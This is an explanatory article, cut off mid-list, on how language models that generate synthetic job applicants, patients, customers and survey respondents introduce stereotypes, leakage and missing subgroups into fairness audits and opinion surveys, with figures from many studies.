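# Inherited bias in fairness audits and surveys that use people simulated by language models

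## Synthetic subjects and what they are used for

A synthetic subject is an invented person whom a large language model writes or plays, such as a job applicant with a résumé, a customer with a complaint or a voter with opinions. Researchers and companies use synthetic subjects in two kinds of study. A fairness audit tests whether a system, such as software that ranks job applicants, treats people differently according to a protected attribute. This is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which unequal treatment is illegal or widely considered wrong. An opinion survey questions a sample of people to estimate what a whole population thinks. Both kinds of study need many people, and using real people costs money, takes time and raises privacy concerns, so a language model can write substitutes instead. But the model learned to describe people from human text, including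 the stereotypes in it, and whatever it adds to the substitutes can end up in the study's results.

### The correspondence study

Social scientists were using invented job applicants long before language models could generate them. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reported the best-known experiment of this kind. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Half the résumés carried a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and half a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. The economists estimated that a white name increased callbacks by as much as eight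 additional years of experience would.

The result is convincing because of the order in which they did things. They began with real résumés from two job sites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped in schools and employers from the other city, so that nobody's own résumé went out. Then they sorted the résumés into better and worse ones. Only after that did a random draw decide which name went on which résumé. Applicants with white names ended up with 7.86 years of experience on average and applicants with Black names with 7.83, and 72% of each group had a college degree. That left the names as the only explanation for the gap in callbacks. (A callback is still not a job offer, and a name signals race only to an employer who notices it.)

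Paper applications also avoided two problems with earlier audits, which had sent trained actors to interviews in matched pairs, one white and one from a minority. Training could not make two actors identical, and because the actors knew the purpose of the study, their beliefs about employers could affect how they behaved.

### Profiles, users and respondents

In many newer audits, the system under test, meaning the one whose fairness the audit measures, is a language model. Auditors can give software the same résumé twice without raising suspicion, so they can use counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs identical except for the protected attribute or a signal of it, such as a name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 such pairs and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white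 names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The researchers assembled the applicants from lists of schools and employers by a fixed procedure, without using a language model, so the models appear only as systems under test.

A language model can also write or play the synthetic subjects in an audit, in which case it is called the generator. Auditors vary widely in how much they leave to it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left it fairly little in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 résumés for real job descriptions in Singapore, each with blank fields for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They told the model to give every candidate some small weakness, because a perfect résumé leaves no room for a better score. The researchers then filled the blanks themselves,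 using lists of markers for four ethnic groups and two sexes, and tested 18 models on the resulting 4,000 variants. The models tended to favor résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, delegated much more of the work to language models. In their pipeline, built at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, a chain of language-model agents writes both the neutral résumés and the versions that signal sex, age, place of residence, language or disability.

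Besides written profiles like these, synthetic subjects include simulated users, which are language models that play the customer in a conversation with the system under test. An auditor can have a simulated user bring the same complaint to a chatbot as a young man and as an old woman, then compare the replies. Because the simulated user writes new text at every turn, the auditor cannot fix the whole input in advance, as they can with a résumé. A persona is a short description of a person, used either as a test input or as an instruction telling a model whom to imitate. Designers also interview simulated users to learn what customers might want. *PersonaCite* (2026), which proposes a way to tie such interviews to evidence, notes that conversational personas mostly rely on the wording of a prompt and lack any systematic means of verification.

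The remaining use of synthetic subjects is to answer surveys. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers from a language model told to answer as people with given characteristics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term and the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and turned each participant's answers into a first-person backstory covering characteristics such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They ended each backstory with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, assigned to each candidate's name.

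The reasoning behind this takes one line of probability. Write *V* for a vote and *B* for a backstory. The share of votes in a population is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

The people whose writing fills the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model's own P(B) is wrong. Taking the backstories from a representative survey repairs that term. P(V | B), how a person of a given description votes, still comes entirely from the model, and the method is only as good as that term. Argyle and colleagues called its accuracy "algorithmic fidelity" and tested it on three elections:

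| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation, all respondents | Correlation, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The overall correlations are high, but the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes. Among independents, whose party label doesn't indicate their vote, the match nearly disappears by 2020, though the researchers point out that independents are hard for anyone to predict. A further test showed that a silicon sample can get the relationships between answers roughly right and still be far off on the percentages. The researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's answers and had it predict the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data, but GPT-3 labelled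 76% of the respondents as men, when 48% were, and gave minor candidates 52% of the vote instead of 8%.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reran classic experiments on human behavior with even simpler personas, each consisting of a surname and a title such as Mr, Ms or Mx. This reverses the use of names in correspondence studies, since the name now specifies whom the model should imitate.

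### The case for synthetic subjects

Most arguments for the practice start with cost. Argyle and colleagues paid $75 for the 15,626 queries of their voting study and $1,428 for the most expensive of their three studies. Human interviews keep getting more expensive, and fewer people agree to give them. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. Speed is another argument. A social scientist can try out question wordings or hypotheses on a silicon sample and save the human participants for the version that matters, a use Argyle and colleagues recommend.

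Privacy is an older argument for synthetic data. Well before language models existed, statistical offices were releasing artificial records to protect the people in the real ones, as Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) recount in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*. Bertrand and Mullainathan exchanged schools and employers between two cities to disguise the owners of the real résumés they adapted, which would have been unnecessary with résumés invented by a model.

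Another argument for synthetic subjects is that they can represent people whom surveys rarely reach. A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to draw conclusions about the group, while a language model can generate a thousand on request. This argument is the most tempting but probably the weakest, because a thousand simulated members contain no more information about the group than the model does, and a small group is likely to have produced less text for the model to learn from.

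The best argument for using synthetic subjects in fairness audits is that they make the audits easier to repeat. Companies often retrain and redeploy their matching software, and Yashwant and colleagues point out that matched résumés made by hand cannot keep up. Gao and colleagues' results support this point. Within OpenAI's models alone, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favor of white names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favor of Black names in 2024, and to no significant gap in 2026, so an audit of one release is a poor guide to the next. Even so, Yashwant and colleagues offer their method as a complement to audits that people design.

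### How far the practice has spread

By 2025 there was enough research to need literature reviews. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed persona experiments at leading AI conferences from January 2023 to April 2025. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) searched work since January 2023 and found 61 papers that advocate using language models in place of human participants, 52 of which include experiments. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026), a skeptic, put the whole field at "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers".

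*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the consumer-goods maker Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human respondents across 57 surveys on personal-care products. The simulated answers reached about 90% of the reliability of human ones. The questions were hypothetical, so the figure measures agreement with survey answers and doesn't show what people would buy.

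Political uses followed in 2026. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, described how campaigns are now being promised focus groups of hundreds or thousands of invented voters, of any age, region or religion. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tried silicon samples on the US midterm elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* also tried them, in 14 Senate races, and found that their typical error in the margin was 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells access to human panels, so it had an interest in that outcome, though 14 races with known results are a fair test. The Pew Research Center, a major American survey organization, has declined to use the method for its own polls. Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI*,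 "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

### An instrument with biases of its own

A study with synthetic subjects uses a language model as part of its measuring instrument, and the model introduces two biases. It stereotypes when told to write a member of some group, adding features that its training text associates with that group. It also homogenizes, making the synthetic subjects more alike than the real people they stand for. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) argued that models "misportray and flatten" groups, and supported the claim with data from four models and 3,200 human participants. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reported both problems in Pew's own trial, where simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and almost all gave the same answer to some questions.

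Suppose an auditor asks a generator for a male and a female version of the same engineer, and it gives the man seven years of experience and the woman six. The extra year is leakage, which is content that the generator changes along with the protected attribute. A screening program that scores only experience will rank the man higher. The audit will then report discrimination against women, even though the program's direct effect, the change in output caused by the protected attribute alone with everything else fixed, is zero. Homogenization can produce the opposite error. A program that penalizes career breaks will pass the audit if none of the generated women has taken one. In both cases the finding contains inherited bias, the part of a result that comes from the generator's stereotypes or omissions.

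In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, an extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by 0.4 percentage points, about the same size as the smallest racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found significant. Employers in 2001 and language models in 2026 may value a year of experience differently, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. A small error by the generator can have an effect as large as the differences these audits look for.

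Surveys and audits also need opposite things from a generator. Argyle and colleagues saw a model's biases as a resource, because a model that has absorbed how groups differ can reproduce each group's answers when given the right backstory. A survey needs those associations to be accurate. An audit with counterfactual pairs needs applicants who differ only in the protected attribute, so even an accurate association does harm. If men in some trade have more experience on average, a generator that writes them that way spoils the pair. Trained actors can introduce the same problem through their beliefs, as the generator does here through its associations. Yashwant and colleagues warn of this problem and of a related one, self-preference, which is a model's tendency to rate text written by itself or its own family more highly.

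In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the related term "bias inheritance" for what happens when developers fine-tune a model on text that a biased model wrote. They mixed generated text into real data at shares of up to 50% and found, for example, that the resulting models classified men's professional biographies more accurately and women's less accurately. Researchers can expose this bias by testing the new model on real biographies. An audit or survey that uses simulated people involves no such training, so the bias directly affects the reported number, and the auditor has no real data to check that number against without collecting some.

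## What a model adds when it writes a person of a given group

An audit with synthetic subjects begins with a request to a model for a profile, such as a résumé for Maria Garcia or a self-description by an Asian woman. The request fixes one or two facts and the model invents the rest. If it invents different things for different groups, there is leakage before any test has started. Researchers measure this by sending hundreds or thousands of requests that differ only in the group and comparing the resulting profiles. Most of their measurements concern models released before 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem in current models. They are more useful as a list of things to look for.

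### Résumés from a name

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, gave GPT-3.5 little more than a name. They told it that the person was applying for a position in the United States and asked for a concise résumé with education, skills and up to three jobs. They used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, and collected ten résumés per name, 320 in total. From a published collection that other researchers had validated, they chose names that clearly signaled gender and ethnicity, sounded about equally working-class and middle-class, and did not suggest an immigrant.

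The women's résumés showed about 16 months' less work experience than the men's. The gap appeared among the Black, Hispanic and white names but not among the Asian ones. Having an Asian name also reduced an applicant's experience by nearly 18 months.

GPT-3.5 listed languages on 35% of the résumés, though the prompt didn't mention them. Spanish appeared on 65% of the résumés with Hispanic names, and 45% of those with Asian names listed a language, most often Mandarin or Japanese. The researchers had picked names meant to avoid suggesting immigration, but 15 of the 80 Asian-named applicants had studied and worked in Asia, and three of the 80 Hispanic-named applicants had done so in Mexico. No white or Black applicant had any foreign education or work experience. One Hispanic woman's résumé had a separate section stating that she held a green card.

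Women's résumés had no more gaps the length of a maternity leave than men's did. Women's jobs were less senior, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 16-month figure is imprecise because it comes from only 320 résumés. The prompt also didn't specify an occupation, so part of that 16-month difference could come from the different jobs the model gave women.

For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés in June 2024, 20 for each pairing of 32 names with 54 occupations. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience. Within the same occupation, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. The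 male and female names were similar in popularity and in the age they suggest, so old-fashioned men's names don't explain the result.

The real workforce doesn't explain it either. In US census data from 2009 onward, Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the ages of working men and women, and no tendency for occupations with more women to have younger workers. They compared only age, so the gap in experience could still be real, because careers could differ in length for other reasons.

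The study also included 2,700 résumés generated from prompts that gave no name or gender. Compared with the candidates in these résumés, the women were younger and less experienced, and the men were older and more experienced. An auditor therefore can't treat the male résumés as neutral and correct only the female ones.

In a second experiment, Armstrong and colleagues attached the same 32 names to real résumés and had GPT-3.5 score them. The differences were small. On one of three prompts, white names scored roughly one point out of 100 higher than the others. The researchers remarked that the writing task had revealed more and larger biases than the scoring task. An auditor who has a model do the writing may therefore introduce more bias than the system under test contains.

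### Self-descriptions

What a model adds is easier to see in a free self-description than in a résumé, where conventions limit the additions. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." to collect 2,700 personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering every combination of five ethnic groups and three genders.

Their method uses the linguistic idea of markedness. Speakers tend to mention a person's group only when it differs from the assumed default, so they often call a white lawyer "a lawyer" but a Black lawyer "a Black lawyer". The researchers took white people and men as the defaults. For every other group, they looked for words that appeared significantly more often in that group's personas than in the default ones (a z-score above 1.96, the usual 95% threshold). A word counted as typical of Asian women only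 if it passed this test against both the white personas and the male ones.

The words that set the white personas apart were mostly plain descriptions of coloring, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Those for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", those for Latinas included "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". Middle Eastern personas wore headscarves and were religious.

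Deleting the group label from such a text doesn't hide the group. Cheng and colleagues stripped out pronouns and all explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity, then trained a simple classifier to pick out each group's personas from the rest. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4. (That number flatters the classifier a little, since any one group is a minority of the personas and "not this group" is usually the correct answer.)

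People also write stereotypes when told to imagine being someone else, so a model's personas should be compared with descriptions by people given the same instruction. Cheng and colleagues used descriptions from an earlier experiment, in which white and Black Americans described themselves and then described themselves as an imagined person of a given race. Among the human descriptions, those of an imagined Black self contained the most stereotypes. The two models' personas contained even more, as measured by counting words from published lists of stereotypes.

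Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared personas written by language models with people's descriptions of themselves. They asked 126 Americans six questions about their character, values, skills and daily life, and got 756 answers. They had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5) answer the same questions as people with the same characteristics, for a total of 1,512 personas.

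One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote about her five children, her volunteer work as a patient advocate, and the time she spends in doctors' offices because of a severely impaired immune system. Given her race, age, sex, occupation, birthplace and relationship status, GPT-4o described an African American woman whose defining trait was resilience and who had often been the only woman and person of color in the room. The description is plausible, but every detail follows from the demographic label and none is specific to her.

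Word counts across the whole collection show the same pattern. Distinctive words in the models' Black personas included "resilience", "justice", "jazz" and "atlanta". Those in the Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", and those in the Asian personas included "immigrant" and "kimchi". Human participants of every race wrote mostly about people, work, family and their day.

Part of this contrast comes from the study design, since the models' prompts all stated a race while the participants had no particular reason to mention theirs. *Marked Personas* gives better evidence that the models exaggerate, because it also gave people a race in their instructions. *A Tale of Two Identities* is more useful for judging what simulated people lack compared with real ones.

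### Why flattering stereotypes pass a filter

These additions are nearly all compliments, so an auditor is unlikely to catch them with a toxicity filter, which scores a text for insults, threats and hostility, or a sentiment analyzer, which scores how positive or negative the wording is. Cheng and colleagues ran their personas through VADER, a sentiment analyzer with a scale from −1 to +1. The personas written by GPT-4 averaged 0.83 and those written by GPT-3.5 averaged 0.93, and none of the words that distinguished the groups was negative.

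Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used the same tool to score the sentiment of answers from models and from people. The average scores for each racial group ranged from 0.91 to 0.95 for the models' answers and from 0.47 to 0.83 for the human answers. A filter that rejects negative text would remove the human answers first.

A more basic problem is that a filter reads one text at a time. Nothing is wrong with a single persona that contains the word "resilient", but the word forms a stereotype when it appears repeatedly for Black women and hardly ever for white men. Finding that pattern requires comparing the two sets of personas.

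Checking personas against a list of known stereotypes fails for a related reason. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from a list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because the model used "tall" and "athletic" for nearly everyone. The insulting words on the list, such as "lazy" and "criminal", never appeared in the models' personas, although human writers used a wider range of the listed words.

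Cheng and colleagues suspect that efforts to remove bias explain some of the flattery. In a rating guide that OpenAI had published, the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether a text "denigrates a protected class", which praise doesn't do. They also noticed that GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinctive word only for women and "powerful" only for Black personas, which would fit an attempt to correct older stereotypes. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI had not disclosed its methods. Whatever the cause, the praise still makes the groups differ, and if one applicant's summary contains an extra compliment, the applicants no longer differ only by group.

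### Identities that the model supplies

So far the auditor has named a group and the model has added the circumstances. Whenever a prompt gives only the circumstances, such as "a patient with heart failure" or "an anxious customer", the model adds the group instead.

Doctors noticed this early because medical schools teach from invented cases. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tested GPT-4 on writing such cases and on other clinical tasks. According to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2024), when they asked for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time. Black Americans do get sarcoidosis more often than white Americans, but a set of cases in which almost every patient is Black makes being Black seem almost part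 of the definition of the disease.

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 patient cases, 1,000 for each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, using ten different prompts. They then compared the cases with national statistics. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. Men made up 90% of its heart-failure patients, compared with about half of real patients.

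GPT-4o came closer to the real figures. It wrote too many men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women in the other four, by an average of 17 points. Because the errors went in both directions, an auditor could not fix them by adding a constant share of women. Some errors were also still large. For heart attacks, 93% of its patients were men, while the real figure is about 61%.

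With diseases, the models at least exaggerate a true distribution. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) report identities for which they found no such basis. They started with 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had given to a personality questionnaire in an earlier project. The questionnaire had 24 yes-or-no questions. They gave each set to five models released in 2024 or earlier and asked for a person who would answer that way, including the person's gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Then they altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior, and repeated the exercise.

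| Model | Non-binary, original answers | Non-binary, maximum psychoticism | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 88.8% | 29.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 96.7% | 3.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two of the five models turned nearly everyone with a high psychoticism score into a non-binary or LGBTQ+ person. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to sexual orientation or gender identity, and they worry that the models treat these identities as pathological. In studies of people, high scores also go with creativity and weaker religious belief, so the models may have responded to signs of unconventionality rather than hostility, which would still be stereotyping, though of a milder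 kind.

The result for neuroticism, the only other trait the researchers altered, was more consistent with research on people, in which women tend to score higher than men. When the researchers maximized neuroticism, the share of women among Claude's personas rose from 88% to 98%.

The distinction matters less for an audit than it might seem. If a designer varies the tempers of simulated customers to make them lifelike but lets the generator choose their identities, the rude customers may also differ from the polite ones in gender or sexual orientation. If the system under test then treats rude customers worse, the result will look like discrimination. The extreme scores in this experiment exaggerate the danger, since few designers would set every answer on a scale to its maximum. Still, there is little reason to run the risk, because designers can easily avoid it by stating each customer's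 identity in the prompt and assigning tempers at random within each group.

### Newer models

The broadest test of whether newer models add less is the Persona Brainstorm Audit, which Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, ran on 12 models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. They asked each model to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and repeated the request until they had 10,000 different profiles per model, or 120,000 in total. Each profile listed a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest in a fixed, machine-readable format.

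The researchers then crossed the first four attributes, which describe identity, with the last four, which describe social position and tastes. This gives 16 pairs, such as gender and occupation. For each pair they measured how strongly one attribute predicts the other, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / ( n · min(k − 1, r − 1) ) )

Here *n* is the number of personas, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how far the counts in a table differ from the counts expected if the attributes were unrelated. It is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all cells.

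Suppose a model writes 100 women and 100 men. It makes 80 of the women nurses and 20 engineers, and does the reverse for the men. If gender and job were unrelated, each of the four cells would hold 50 people. Each cell differs from that by 30, so χ² is 4 × 30² / 50 = 72, and V is √(72 / 200) = 0.6. V ranges from 0, when gender doesn't help predict the job, to 1, when gender fully determines it.

The V that marks a very high association depends on the size of the table. When the attribute with fewer categories has four, the threshold is 0.29. Cao and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that 1.0 marks the threshold in every table.

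On this scale the averages for OpenAI's main models fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, the lowest of all 12 models. They then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5, both released in 2025. The averages didn't consistently rise or fall with model size either. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest average, 0.97, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, had the same average as GPT-4. These results show that an auditor can't assume an upgrade has fixed the problem and should repeat the measurement after each one. The audit included no model from 2026, so it doesn't show how today's generators would score.

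Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so a model that made most engineers women would score as badly as one that made most engineers men. It also doesn't measure whether an association matches the real world, where ethnicity and education, for instance, are related. A score of zero is therefore the right target for an audit with matched applicants but not for a survey.

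Names had the strongest associations, averaging 1.11 across the four social attributes, and name and occupation was the strongest of the 16 pairs. This fits what Armstrong and colleagues saw in their résumés. But the statistic tends to be too high when a table has many cells with few entries, as a table of names easily can. The name-and-occupation score was also the least stable when Cao and colleagues varied the number of personas, so names' lead over gender and ethnicity may be partly an artifact.

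The researchers also added an instruction to represent diversity, avoid stereotypes and keep the descriptions neutral. None of the 16 associations became significantly weaker, though the scores changed and some models switched ranks. The test involved few models and could have missed a modest improvement. The results don't support the common practice of adding "avoid stereotypes" to a prompt and assuming that it worked.

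### Choosing a name or a label, free text or a template

An auditor can signal the group with a name or state it outright. A name reveals ethnicity or sex as a real résumé would, without hinting at the study's purpose. But it also suggests class, generation and country of birth, and the generator can respond to any of these. Choosing names carefully helps limit these associations for human readers, but it doesn't stop the model from acting on them, as the invented years in Asia and Mexico show. Names can't signal some attributes, such as disability, so the auditor has to state those outright.

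Stating a label removes the ambiguity, but the model then tends to write about the label, as the persona studies found. Adding detail to the prompt doesn't fix this. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, from race alone up to a full profile with occupation and relationship status, and racial markers stayed prominent in all of them. The fuller prompts made the answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the human ones.

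Only one of these studies comes close to comparing a name with a label directly. In a separate condition, Guilbeault and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini no name and told it to include the applicant's gender in the résumé. The men were 1.3 years older than the women, compared with 1.6 years when the prompt supplied names. The model chose the gender itself, so this isn't quite the same as an auditor stating it, but the similar gaps suggest that the association between women and youth doesn't depend on particular names. Amidei and colleagues cite research in which seemingly minor changes to how a prompt introduced a person's identity substantially changed the stereotyping, so it is worth trying several wordings before settling on one.

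The other choice is between free writing and a fixed template. Free writing lets in whatever the model adds, such as a grandmother's recipes, resilience, an admiring tone or a green card. It is also laborious to check. Armstrong and colleagues had to develop a codebook and read all 320 résumés themselves to find out what GPT-3.5 had added.

A template with set fields keeps out most of the prose and makes the rest easy to count. It doesn't remove the associations, which were high in the Persona Brainstorm Audit even though its profiles contained only short entries in a fixed format. Each field the model fills can introduce another difference between groups. When Guilbeault and colleagues asked for a date of birth, GPT-4o mini had to invent an age, and it invented different ages for women and men.

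The safest arrangement is a template in which the auditor, not the model, sets every field that the system under test could plausibly use, including experience, graduation year, languages and employers. The model can then be told to turn these facts into readable sentences without adding others. It still chooses the adjectives, though, and the auditor loses much of the labor savings that made using a model attractive. Tan and colleagues partly followed this approach in their Singapore audit by filling in some of the fields themselves.

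## Who is missing from a generated population

An audit usually needs hundreds or thousands of synthetic subjects to represent the real applicants, patients or customers. The pool can misrepresent them even if every profile is plausible. It may contain too many or too few members of some group. It may also have the right share of each group but combine traits wrongly. For example, a pool of 100 people can include 50 women and 50 engineers but no women who are engineers. Or the members of a group may be so alike that the auditor learns little more from a thousand of them than from a few dozen.

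*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of research on variety in model output, calls the disappearance of a group "erasure" and distinguishes it from stereotyping, which distorts the members who do appear. An auditor who reads the profiles for stereotypes will not notice erasure, because the missing people have no profiles.

### Shares in 41 occupations

The clearest evidence on group shares comes from *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations and let the models choose each worker's race and gender. For each occupation, they collected 10,000 profiles from each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 from DeepSeek V3.1. They made each request in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust a profile to balance earlier ones. They compared the results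 with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023.

Averaged over all occupations and models, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low. The Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12 points too high. The models differed considerably. The table gives each model's estimated error, in percentage points, for an occupation where the group's real share is at its median.

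| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −23.7 | −10.9 | +4.7 | −2.8 | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −44.3 | −10.8 | +6.8 | +12.6 | −7.6 |
| Mistral-medium | −34.6 | −11.1 | +12.5 | −4.1 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −17.7 | −10.6 | −0.5 | −3.7 | +9.1 |

The shortfall in the Black column is the most serious. The median real share is only about 11%, so the shortfall means that all four models generated almost no Black workers in a typical occupation. GPT-4's output had exceptions for a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver.

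The white shortfall looks larger, but it is partly due to how workers are counted. The Bureau counts a worker who is both white and Hispanic in both groups, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their people. Even an accurate pool would therefore seem to lack white workers if each person had a single label. The four average errors add up to −11 points instead of zero, which suggests that double counting explains about a third of the white shortfall. Double counting should matter much less for the Black shortfall, since relatively few Hispanic Americans identify as Black.

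An average over occupations can mislead, as the Asian figures show. Three of the models put slightly too few Asian workers in a typical occupation, and the overall excess comes largely from extreme cases. The Asian share was 87 percentage points too high among Mistral's biologists and 82 points too high among DeepSeek's librarians. An auditor testing software for one job needs the figures for that job.

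Many of these errors arise because a model gives nearly everyone in an occupation the same identity. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral made every single worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of them. Van der Linden and colleagues measured this concentration with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over all groups

Here *p* is a group's share of the profiles. H is 0 when everyone belongs to one group. Its maximum, reached when all groups are equally large, is 1 for two genders and 2 for four ethnic groups. For race, the real workforce averaged about 1.3 per occupation, while GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. Gemini scored 1.26, close to reality, but had the largest shortfall of white workers of the four models. It spread workers across groups about as widely as the real labor market does, but in the wrong proportions, which a diversity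 score alone would not show.

An auditor also can't predict the direction of an error from stereotypes. In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those the model made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they were the majority of the chefs generated by each of the four models. Women made up 85% of Gemini's software developers, compared with 20% in reality. The researchers think efforts to make the models' output more diverse have overcorrected. Errors in other occupations did follow stereotypes. For example, 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

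The audit used one prompt at default settings, and the companies have since retired some of the model versions. Auditors should therefore count the people from each group in their own pool and compare the counts with official statistics, which takes little work.

### Missing combinations

Models get some combinations of traits wrong, such as sex and earnings. In the occupations for which the Bureau publishes pay separately for men and women, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more. Van der Linden and colleagues found a median gap of zero in three of the models and $750 in Gemini. Equal pay suits counterfactual pairs, but not an audit of how a lender's software affects the women and men who actually apply. If the software penalizes low incomes, it will penalize real women more than real men, and a simulated pool with equal incomes will hide the difference.

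A combination can also be absent altogether, and an invented example shows what this does to a result. Suppose that a program for scoring résumés takes 6 points from Black applicants without a degree and none from Black applicants with one. If 60% of the real Black applicants lack a degree, the average penalty is

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6 points.

If everyone in the generated pool holds a bachelor's degree, as in the résumés that GPT-3.5 wrote for Armstrong and colleagues, the audit will report a penalty of zero because the pool contains no one the program would penalize. The result will be the same with a hundred profiles or a hundred thousand, even if each Black applicant is perfectly matched with a white one.

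An underrepresented subgroup is much less of a problem than a missing one, which weighting cannot restore. If 5% of the Black applicants in the pool lacked a degree, the raw average penalty would be 0.3 points, which an auditor might dismiss. But breaking the scores down by education would reveal the 6-point penalty, and weighting the two subgroups by their real shares would bring the average back to 3.6.

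### When the model fills in the rest

An obvious precaution is to take the basic demographics from official data and let the model add only the details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how well this works. (They are not the team that studied bias inheritance.) For each US state they drew 1,000 people from census data that show how age, sex, race and place of residence occur together. They then prepared four versions of these people:

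- a bare profile with only the census traits, to which no language model contributed;
- a profile in which a model also filled in facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from the Census Bureau's categories;
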